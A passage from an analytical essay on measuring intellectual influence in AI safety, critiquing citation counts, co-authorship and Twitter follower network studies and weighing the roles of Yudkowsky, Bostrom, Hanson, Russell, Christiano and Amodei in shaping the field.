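The easiest ways to raise a count exploit faults in how it is calculated. On LessWrong, an author could split an essay into chapters that link to one another, as Byrnes's and Gross's series do for ordinary reasons. If the ranking excludes self-links, two friends can link to each other's posts. Under full counting, every co-author receives all of a paper's citations, so researchers can raise their counts by adding one another to their author lists. Authors who want language models to cite them may choose subjects that the models favour. Alemohammad and colleagues attributed about 90 percent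 of the variation in one model's preferences to the papers' content, so rewording an abstract might achieve less.

Most of this behaviour is hard to distinguish from honest work. Friends often link to each other because they work on the same problem. An analyst can look for more suspicious patterns, such as a sharp increase in two authors' links to each other just after a ranking appears, or links from passages that make no use of the linked work.

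The simplest protection is to count only references that people made before they knew about the ranking. Raemon's list of posts from 2022 had this advantage because nobody had announced the count beforehand, but an annual version would lose it after the first year. Anyone who updates a ranking regularly should keep the original data so readers can compare references made before publication with later ones.

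## Co-authorship and follower networks as alternatives

Several recent studies of the AI safety community recorded who writes papers with whom, or who follows whom on Twitter (now X), instead of using citations.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call citation data a noisy and imperfect sign of how readers received a work. They preferred co-authorship because it shows most directly that people collaborate and engage with each other's research. Anna Thieser and other social science PhD students mapped AI safety from 200 papers. When a LessWrong reader suggested citation analysis, Thieser replied that the group had seriously considered it but saw no convincing way to adjust citations for age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. She added that it is often unclear whether a citation is favourable, and that the group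 wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who used neither citations nor co-authorship, found that safety and ethics papers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But two groups can write about the same problems without working together, and a co-authorship network can show whether their members publish joint papers.

### Homophily and betweenness

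Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. If each person in a co-authorship network has a label, such as "safety" or "ethics", a simple measure of homophily is the share of ties that join two people with the same label.

Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. If gⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths between authors j and k, and gⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through author i, then

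bᵢ = Σ gⱼₖ(i) / gⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over all connected pairs of other authors. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol write one paper, Carol and Dan write another, and Dan and Eve write a third. Every path from Ann or Bob to Dan or Eve goes through Carol, so her betweenness is 4. Dan lies between Eve and the other three, so his is 3. The rest score 0.

Anyone with only one paper in the corpus scores 0, because their co-authors all have direct ties to one another. *Node Centrality in Weighted Networks* notes that a large proportion of nodes in a network generally have this score.

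*Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality* (Newman, 2001) described people with high betweenness as the most influential in a network because they control the flow of information between others. Newman later pointed out in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* that this assumes information travels only along the shortest paths. It also assumes that information travels through collaborators, but a researcher can learn an idea by reading a stranger's post.

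### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Their keywords matched 11,831 papers, and 6,442 of those, with 20,690 authors, also passed the language model's check. They then kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus.

They found that 83.1 percent of ties were within safety or within ethics. Among ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but it follows from them. A tie between the two fields lowers both groups' figures, while the overall figure counts it only once. Let s be the number of ties within safety, e the number within ethics, and x the number between them. Then

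s / (s + x) = 0.735, so s = 2.774x

e / (e + x) = 0.682, so e = 2.145x

(s + e) / (s + e + x) = 4.918 / 5.918 = 0.831.

Out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 cross between the fields.

If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 51 percent of ties would still join people from the same field, far below the observed 83 percent. Each tie has two ends, and by these figures about 55 percent of the ends belong to safety researchers and 45 percent to ethics researchers, so the expected share is 0.55² + 0.45².

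### The authors in the middle

This calculation leaves out authors labelled "mixed", who make up 51 percent of those analysed. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. They labelled a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

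Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the paper would need a score of both 1 and 0. If the network contained only pure authors, homophily would be 100 percent. The 17 percent of ties that cross between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side or the other, perhaps according to which field's keywords were more common in their papers.

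This changes what the 83.1 percent means. Roytburg and Miller interpret it as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. But only 49 percent of the authors are pure, so ties between two pure authors could make up 83 percent of all ties only if pure authors had many more ties than mixed ones. Mixed authors probably have more ties, because they tend to have written more.

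The keywords also make it easy to be classed as mixed. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a paper that uses the longer phrase matches both. An ethics paper that mentions "validation" also matches a safety keyword. About 9 percent of authors with a single paper are mixed, almost the same as the share of papers that are mixed, but the figure is 51 percent among authors with two or more papers. The label therefore partly measures how much someone has published. It applies equally to a researcher with nine safety papers and one on bias and to a researcher who divides their time evenly between the two fields.

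Treating mixed authors as a third group would probably lower the homophily figure a lot, since every tie between a mixed and a pure author would then count as a tie between groups. The conference version of *Mind the Gap!* links to the data and code, so an analyst can try several rules for grouping authors. Until someone does, 83.1 percent is reasonable evidence that people mostly write with others who have similar interests, but a poor estimate of how wide the divide is.

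### Comparison with random networks

A null model is a randomised version of a network, used to show how large a statistic would be without the pattern under study. Roytburg and Miller used two null models and generated 1,000 random versions of each. The first shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors but kept every tie. The second changed who was tied to whom but kept each author's number of ties.

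The null models matter most for the study's claim about bridges. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers and calculated how many passed through the best-connected people. In their summary, they attribute more than 85 percent of bridging connections to 5 percent of papers, but their detailed results are for authors, and show that the top 5 percent, about 228 people, were on 88.1 percent of the paths. They then removed the best-connected authors and repeated the calculations.

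| Authors removed | Ties within a field | Bridge paths through the top 5% | Same, labels shuffled | Same, ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

If the labels were assigned at random, the top 5 percent would still carry 86.4 percent of the paths. The difference of less than two points is statistically significant, but nearly all of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few people carry most of the paths in other co-authorship networks too. Newman found that in a physics archive, on average 64 percent of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else went through a single collaborator.

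Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile because, when they remove people, the top authors' share of paths falls much faster than in the null models. But their table shows it falling more slowly. After 200 removals, the share has fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The share carried by the top 1 percent, about 46 people, falls to zero after 100 removals in all three networks, probably because those people have all been removed. To test fragility, an analyst should count how many safety and ethics researchers still have any path between them after the removals.

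The rise in homophily is better evidence that a few people matter. Homophily rises to 90.7 percent when the 400 best-connected authors are removed, so a larger share of their ties crossed the divide than of other authors' ties.

The study's distances are harder to interpret. Paths of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The same measure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are farther from one another than from safety researchers, so some of the apparent distance between the fields must come from how thinly connected the ethics researchers are. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is one percentage point and no longer significant.

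### Two hundred hand-picked papers

The network that Thieser's group posted on LessWrong contains 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, who wrote 200 papers between 2015 and 2025. To represent what people in the field regard as its canon, the group started from landmark papers, found more through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers, and compared the result with four reading lists. The prominent researchers they searched for have more papers in the corpus, and therefore more ties, than equally productive researchers they didn't search for.

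The group weighted the ties so that papers with many authors would not overwhelm the rest. They called this Newman's weighting, but it is milder than his original formula. For a paper with n authors, the tie between each pair receives a weight of

1/(n − 1) in Newman's 2001 paper

1/√(n − 1) in the AI safety network.

Newman reasoned that a scientist divides their time among their n − 1 co-authors on a paper. With his formula, an author's ties from one paper add up to 1, so the total for all their papers is the number they co-wrote. With the square root, the ties from one paper add up to √(n − 1), so a paper with 101 authors gives each of them a total of 10, as much as ten papers with one co-author each.

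Large company papers thus keep much of the advantage that the weighting was meant to remove. That advantage can be large. In Newman's physics data, experimentalists, who work in large teams, always topped the list of people closest to everyone else when no weights were used. With weights they no longer dominated, and the fifth best-connected of about 8,000 high-energy theorists had only three listed collaborators.

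In one study of the AI safety network, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions with strong ties to other high-scoring ones. The researchers concluded that the companies are relatively insular, and described AI safety as a trading zone, in which institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money and computing power while remaining independent.

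People with several affiliations make up less than 10 percent of the 1,815 authors but more than 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness, and most of them changed institutions in mid-career. These percentages are only possible if less than a quarter of all authors are above the cutoff, since 60 percent of a quarter is 15 percent. Well over three quarters probably have a betweenness of 0, which leaves far fewer than a quarter above the cutoff.

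If so, the result is less striking than it seems, because an author needs at least two papers in the corpus to score above 0, and usually to show a change of affiliation as well. Comparing only authors with two or more papers would show whether moving between institutions is associated with a central position.

One commenter thought 200 papers were too few and asked whether the group had included work from fellowship programmes, which train new researchers under mentors from other institutions. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The commenter estimated that adding all the papers listed by MATS and similar organisations would bring the corpus to 400 or 500, and suspected that their omission helped explain why universities looked so central.

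The group promised to check every list. They agreed that mentors and fellows might list a university on work done for a fellowship, and planned to see how common this was. When a reader objected that the corpus reflected particular people's idea of the canon, Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance it. The group also planned to eventually repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective corpus.

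Adding more papers would not by itself solve the problem with fellowships. If a MATS fellow lists only a graduate school on a paper, adding that paper makes the university look even more central. The group would also have to record the programme as a separate institution.

### Who follows whom on Twitter

A follower network can include people who rarely write papers, and much of the argument about AI takes place on Twitter. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), the people who make AI news often debate it there before others catch up.

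Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, rank AI commentators on Twitter. Brooks, who also ranked EA Forum authors, started with about 50 accounts that he thought were firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He added other accounts through follower ties and scored them with PageRank, so that a follow from a high-scoring account counted for more. A language model read up to 1,000 tweets from each account to check that the account was mainly about AI. Brooks excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers from the ranking of people.

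The first 50 accounts affect the ranking because their follows determine who comes next. Suppose AI safety advocates and their critics are equally numerous on Twitter, and each side directs 80 percent of its follows to its own members. If 40 of the 50 starting accounts are advocates, then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of their follows go to advocates. Another round lowers that share to about 61 percent, and further rounds would bring it close to 50. An analyst who stops early keeps some of the bias, and repeating the process with a different starting set would show how much remains.

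Brooks removed the largest accounts because he considered them too popular to be informative about a niche community. This makes sense for finding specialists, because if nearly everyone interested in AI follows the head of OpenAI, those follows don't help identify whom specialists respect. But the rule makes the list unsuitable for identifying who has the largest audience, and an author can disappear from it by passing 300,000 followers.

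A later ranking on LessWrong started from six accounts and did not remove the most popular people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came first, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of the original six, came second. Both have well over 300,000 followers, so Brooks's rule would have excluded them. All six starting accounts finished in the top 175 of 749. They may have deserved those places, since the ranking's maker chose them for their public contributions, but their own follows also helped to build the network.

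The six-account ranking also shows that Twitter follows are only loosely related to people's work. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with others, are about 1,000 places apart. The ranking's maker warned that it greatly underrepresents academics and people who seldom use Twitter, such as the researcher Carl Shulman.

*Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010) describes earlier research by Cha and colleagues, who found that Twitter users with many followers do not necessarily get many retweets or mentions. People follow accounts for news, for jokes and to keep an eye on opponents.

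Brooks and Dupuis also counted which websites people linked to on Twitter, LessWrong, the EA Forum and the newsletter site Substack. OpenAI's site ranked first, the Alignment Forum fifth, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's personal site sixth. These links come closer to showing whose work people used, but they bring back problems such as self-links. When a reader questioned a figure in the part on other social networks, Dupuis called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said it wasn't rigorous enough to support hard conclusions.

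### Whose ideas people used

A co-authorship tie shows that two people worked together, but not which of them influenced the other. Co-authorship data also omit anyone who learned from a text without meeting its author. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but neither man's books or posts count toward a place in the network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the two fields.

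Follower ties do have a direction, but they point to a person instead of a work. A researcher who follows Yudkowsky may have changed careers because of his posts or may never have agreed with one.

Co-authorship is not much help in predicting whom people cite. *A small world of citations?* (2011) measured the distance between authors and the people they cite in the co-authorship network. The citing and cited papers shared an author in about 10 percent of citations in the natural sciences and 20 percent in the social sciences. Apart from these, authors showed little tendency to cite people close to them in the network. AI safety could be different, because many of its researchers know one another from a few forums and training programmes.

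Co-authorship can still make citation counts more informative. Thieser found the idea of combining the two fascinating but tricky. A modest version would divide each author's citations into those from former co-authors, those from co-authors of co-authors, and those from everyone else. Citations from the last group are better evidence that an idea spread beyond the author's circle.

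## Who shaped the early debates

By 2018 several companies and universities had AI safety research teams, and most of these teams recognised a common set of questions. Six people make a good test of whether different kinds of evidence point to the same people as responsible: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Russell, Paul Christiano (who worked on alignment at OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (who led OpenAI's safety team before co-founding Anthropic).

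### The most-cited works

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used citations to sort much of the world's research into clusters of related publications. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent contained a safety keyword. They found 42, read samples from the more promising ones and kept eight, with 15,197 papers in total. They also described a ninth cluster of mostly non-technical work on AI's risks and future.

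| Subject | Papers | Most-cited works |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Two papers on adversarial examples, by Szegedy and others (2014) and Goodfellow and others (2015) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Zeiler and Fergus (2014), on what happens inside image classifiers |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | A survey of robots that learn from demonstrations (2009), then two papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Ng and Russell (2000) |
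| AI risks and futures | 1,268 | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), *Superintelligence* (2014), Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) |

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an AI system fail, such as a picture of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system observes behaviour and infers what goal could explain it.

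Four of the six people wrote or co-wrote works in this table. Russell has the paper from 2000, Bostrom has *Superintelligence*, and Amodei and Christiano share *Concrete Problems* with four other authors. Yudkowsky and Hanson have no works in the table, which is unsurprising because CSET's data come from scholarly databases and both men argued mostly on blogs.

The table is weaker evidence about who made people worry about AI. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward learning research had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Russell's paper could therefore have collected most of its citations even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017. Their two leading papers came from machine learning researchers studying an odd weakness of neural networks,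 not from the forums or Bostrom's institute.

The last row is closer to the early debates, but Kurzweil leads it by a wide margin. His book predicted that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and many AI researchers are sceptical of it. Toner and Acharya estimated that only 41 percent of the papers in this cluster were relevant to AI safety. The others included work on the philosophy of intelligence, public opinion and futurism, so Kurzweil's lead partly reflects his popularity outside the field. Moravec probably owes his place to "Moravec's paradox", which writers can cite without any interest in risk. It is the observation that perception and movement need more computing power than abstract thought.

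### Papers that exist because of AI risk

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, from which Kirchner and colleagues built part of their map, takes a stricter approach. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel compiled the database to help donors judge safety organisations. They aimed for complete coverage only of papers, books and reports that 17 such organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. They also included about 570 other items, such as older works and blog posts.

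To qualify for the database, a work had to be written for researchers, contribute something substantial to the safety of transformative AI and be motivated by that problem. The compilers excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without that motivation. This rule comes unusually close to measuring influence because, if the compilers judged every motive correctly, each work in the database would exist partly because people had spread concern about AI safety.

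Motives are hard to judge from a text, though, and the compilers were not specialists. A machine learning researcher objected that their list favoured work from safety organisations. It included a 2019 paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted another he published that year without them. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin.

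The two sides also disagreed about what counts as making a difference. A compiler added the missing paper but expected to drop it later, reasoning that it would have been written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The critic agreed that others would probably have written similar papers within three years, but thought it unreasonable to demand that a paper be irreplaceable. He gave the example of two early papers on verification, which aims to prove that a neural network stays within certain limits. Many researchers had built on them. He suspected that a less successful paper on the same subject from MIRI would have qualified more easily. The compiler conceded this was possible, since MIRI would have spelled out the connection to safety.

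The database's citation tables rank works separately for each year from 2016 to 2020, using counts from Google Scholar, so they leave out *Superintelligence* and the earlier debates on Overcoming Bias. They can show which papers researchers discussed once the field had money and staff, but not who started it. The compilers warned that papers on near-term problems, such as self-driving cars, could dominate because they have a wider audience. They also thought that citations at best measured how much people discussed a paper.

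Another problem with MIRI's rank is that by 2020 the institute had stopped publishing most of its research. Apart from blog posts, its only works from that year in the database had been available as preprints for several years. In *AI safety*, a statistical survey of the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) attribute MIRI's decision to security concerns. They add that a considerable amount of interesting research appears only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, which makes others more likely to reinvent it. A low paper count is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking went on at Yudkowsky's institute.

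### A list of founders

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered a list from memory in a LessWrong discussion. He sorted the central people in AI safety into four waves and named eleven "founders", who set up the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson
- Scott Alexander, the blogger
- Wei Dai, who worked on cryptography and decision theory
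- Carl Shulman, a researcher
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind
- Holden Karnofsky, who directed grants to the field at the foundation Open Philanthropy
- Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute
- Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking
- Geoff Anders, who founded the research group Leverage

Christiano is in the second wave, which Ngo called the "old guard". Ngo did not name Russell or Amodei, but he gave only a few examples for the later waves, so Amodei's absence means little. Ngo warned that he based the list on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". He also said he had the most insightful conversations with people who had been around from the beginning, so his choice of names may partly reflect whom he enjoyed talking to.

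Even so, the list reflects influence that citation data can't, because several of the founders spent much of their time running organisations, giving away money or talking to people. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, claims no new ideas and credits conversations with others, "especially Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman". Citing the essay adds to neither man's citation count. Shulman also seems to have held some of Amodei's views on alignment early, but published them much later.

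Introducing people can matter as much as publishing an article. Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind, at an event that Yudkowsky's institute hosted with Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for a book about DeepMind, writes that the endorsement "meant a lot". But Thiel's partner Luke Nosek was mainly responsible for their fund's first investment in the company, so it's unclear how much difference the endorsement made.

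Bostrom's institute began with a similar encounter. In *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a veteran of the institute says a donor named Martin was "blown away" after hearing Bostrom speak about existential risk. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute later became one of the largest producers of technical safety papers in the TAI database. Citations to those papers count toward the people who wrote them, some of whom might not have had the time or salary to do so without Bostrom.

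Credit of this kind can be extended indefinitely. Ngo notes that the economist Tyler Cowen hired Hanson, and concludes that Cowen played a significant part in forming the community around LessWrong. Few people would list Cowen among those who shaped AI safety, but crediting him rests on the same argument as crediting Bostrom for Martin's money.

### What newcomers read

Outsiders have also studied how the field's ideas spread. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, examined AI safety as an "epistemic culture", meaning a group's shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. They published the study in the journal *First Monday*, in a 2024 special issue on AI and power.

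Ahmed and colleagues studied four areas in which the community forms and works: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and forum debates, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce risks from AI. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations then spread the ideas further.

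The study doesn't rank individuals, but it suggests a reason to be careful with counts. If campus groups and career advisers give newcomers the same few books, the newcomers will later cite those books together, so their citations will partly reflect one organiser's choice of reading. More broadly, the special issue's editors argue in their introduction, quoted by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications.

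Participants' own accounts fit this pattern. One person in the discussion of Ngo's list reported that about a dozen people who had attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now worked full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the university. It is unlikely that so many of them decided to enter the field independently. Invitations from friends probably influenced them more than any author did, even if they all went on to read Bostrom.

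The testimony in Transformer that Yudkowsky's writing led many prominent researchers to join the field is valuable because it directly concerns what influenced their decision. But it covers only people who stayed and became prominent, and people tend to remember a striking book better than a series of conversations. A survey of all newcomers within a few months of their joining, covering what they had read and whom they knew, would be more reliable.

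Reading an author also doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone who hosted about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023 got a fair impression of how well at least half of them knew the main alignment concepts, and judged that only two clearly understood the ten or so most important ones.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, started a long argument on the EA Forum about how much people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the first arguments and had perhaps thought about the subject for longer than anyone else. But he thought Yudkowsky's record of dramatic and overconfident predictions cancelled out these advantages. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade.

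Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and later admitted that he had not done enough to defend his overall conclusion. His reason for writing is more informative about influence: Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, which ranked fifth in LessWrong's link count for 2022, had caused a strong reaction despite containing no significant new arguments. Garfinkel could not imagine the same post having nearly as much effect under another name, and inferred that many readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held these beliefs. His explanation is plausible, though the post's bleak message may also have attracted attention.

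Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on the subject, and that a mixed record comes with working on new questions. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought the main reason to defer to someone is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that exact probabilities matter less. He found it more telling that the effective altruism movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

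This shift is good evidence of influence only if Yudkowsky caused it. AI systems also improved enormously in those years, which could have changed people's minds without him. Ngo answers that hindsight makes the early arguments look easier to invent than they were.

Another commenter judged Yudkowsky the best person to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014 and one of the ten best afterwards. The commenter added that Bostrom had probably been slightly better over the whole period.

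Garfinkel used a thought experiment to separate reliability from influence. If Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, he would have had no influence, but his record of predictions would be just as good or bad. An author can also change a whole field by being wrong. Garfinkel was arguing against deference, so he had less reason than an admirer to exaggerate when he credited Yudkowsky with massively increasing the number of people who think about AI risk.

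### Christiano's posts and Amodei's unpublished document

Ngo returned to the field's history in a series of posts in 2026. The second, *What just happened?*, describes a change of approach that began around 2015. MIRI had mostly looked for a theory of how an ideal intelligent agent would work. Christiano suggested preparing for "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI that engineers build with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

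Ngo presents Christiano's blog posts as the main arguments that changed the community's outlook. He relies on them partly because Amodei, one of the main people behind the new approach, published little about his views. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long document on the power of simply scaling up AI systems but never released it. Ngo thanks Christiano for recording his thoughts in enough detail to examine a decade later, and warns that others influenced events in ways that are harder to trace. Like a citation count, written history is therefore biased towards people who left documents.

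Citation counts can miss Hanson's part in the shift toward expecting a slower transition. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would overtake humanity, and Yudkowsky expected a much faster jump. Christiano's 2018 argument for a slower transition drew partly on Hanson's arguments, although Christiano gave more weight to general intelligence. Someone who adopted the slower view after reading Christiano might never cite Hanson. PageRank could give Hanson some of the credit, but only if the corpus includes the posts and Christiano linked to the debate.

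### Six people compared

The table combines the evidence. The forum ratings are rough because they rely partly on the 2022 link count, which came after the period in question.

| Person | Papers and books | Forums | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | low | high | high |
| Bostrom | high | low | high |
| Hanson | low | high at first, lower later | fairly high |
| Christiano | high, as a co-author | high | high, mainly after 2013 |
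| Russell | high | low | limited |
| Amodei and co-authors | high | low, except Christiano | high for the years after 2015 |

Only Christiano, who wrote both papers and posts, ranks high on every measure. A reader would overlook Yudkowsky using only the citation data, or Bostrom using only LessWrong's links. Participants' testimony corrects both mistakes, but it comes mostly from people who used the forums, which may be why it contains so little about Russell.

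Russell's influence probably reached people who didn't read LessWrong. His Center for Human-Compatible AI was, like Bostrom's institute, among the largest producers of technical papers in the TAI database. He was also an established AI professor, which gave students a respectable place to do such work. His high rank in CSET's data may be correct, but it comes from a 2000 paper that has little to do with this influence.

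Bostrom and Yudkowsky made similar arguments to different audiences, and Karnofsky's case shows how their influence could combine. By Ngo's account, Karnofsky heard the arguments of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, in 2007 and was not convinced. He later wrote that the most important fact about MIRI, for him, had been its lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts. He changed his mind because of the praise prominent people gave Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant for AI safety in 2015.

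Part of the difference between Amodei's and Yudkowsky's standing in the research literature comes from how Open Philanthropy distributed its grants. In 2017, according to Ngo, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI, or about 9 percent of the total. Researchers at OpenAI and the universities could hire students and publish papers, which collected citations that MIRI's theorists had little chance of matching.

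### Whose problems researchers took up

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did well at getting readers to work on their general question, which an author can fail to do even with many readers. The question was how to make sure that an AI system far more capable than people has goals that people would want, and the TAI database contains hundreds of works that try to answer parts of it. Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers up to 2019. They found that research on value alignment had grown suddenly "from relative obscurity", and considered it the field's most important long-term subject.

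*Concrete Problems* turned the general question into tasks for machine learning researchers. Toner and Acharya describe it as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers, written to make philosophical worries technical. It set out five problems. Three of them are among the eleven topics that Juric and colleagues searched for:

- reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted
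- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without causing disasters
- distributional shift, which occurs when a system encounters conditions unlike those in its training

All three were among the topics with few papers by 2019. The field grew mainly through interpretability research, which *Concrete Problems* did not list among its five problems. Researchers evidently cited the paper more readily than they adopted its agenda, at least in its first three years.

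The count could be too low, because topics go by several names. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because papers in many areas of machine learning use the term, which could have inflated the count. Juric and colleagues also suspected that the low counts for reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) partly reflected organisations' decisions not to publish. Still, the contrast with adversarial examples is large. That problem came from two papers on image classifiers and accounted for most of CSET's robustness clusters within a few years.

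### Whose solutions lasted

Yudkowsky originally planned for MIRI to work out the theory of a safe, self-improving AI and then build it with a small team, but this plan did not last. Wei Dai cites the plan as evidence against Ngo's description of the early community as a model of clear thinking. Some researchers continue the theoretical work under the name agent foundations. One early contributor, credited in a well-known paper on the subject with its main result, sees little connection between this work and the AI systems that companies are now building. He calls the subject "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

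Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the method that lasted. People compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others first used it to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, as in their 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Researchers at OpenAI then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

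Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to have many copies of a safe but limited AI system work together on harder tasks, would have ranked higher in a count of forum discussions. Alignment researchers talked about it far more around 2018. Yudkowsky objected that the difficulty was hidden in the interactions between the copies. According to Ngo, the engineering work on human feedback soon had little to do with this theory. Christiano's most discussed solution was therefore not the one companies adopted.

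Companies' use of a method doesn't prove that it makes AI safe. Ngo argues that much of the work on human feedback looks the same as what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done. Christiano has defended the work, but he doubts that human feedback was very important for ChatGPT. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo disagrees and mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained with human feedback and behaved erratically. If Christiano is right, human feedback, the most successful method to come out of alignment research, made less difference than its use suggests.

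### How much would have happened anyway

People who think the founders get too much credit can point to earlier warnings. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of a coming "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published an essay on how humanity might survive the arrival of superhuman intelligence. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's list said that this essay alone had established many of the ideas the field later used. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to create superintelligence as fast as possible. He turned to safety only around 2000.

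Much of what Yudkowsky taught was also available elsewhere. Garfinkel learned about cognitive biases, Bayesian reasoning and expected utility from college courses and popular books before he came across LessWrong or effective altruism. He concluded that the movement would probably have known these ideas without Yudkowsky. In CSET's data, the technical areas of adversarial examples, interpretability and inverse reinforcement learning also all had leading papers that showed no obvious influence from the founders.

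The founders' influence also overlapped. Suppose 100 people entered the field because of Yudkowsky, Bostrom or both. Without Yudkowsky's writing, 70 of them would still have entered, and without Bostrom's, 60 would have. Yudkowsky then made the difference for 30 people and Bostrom for 40, and the other 30 would have entered because of either one. A survey that let people name both would record 60 mentions of Yudkowsky and 70 of Bostrom, overstating the influence of each even if everyone answered accurately.

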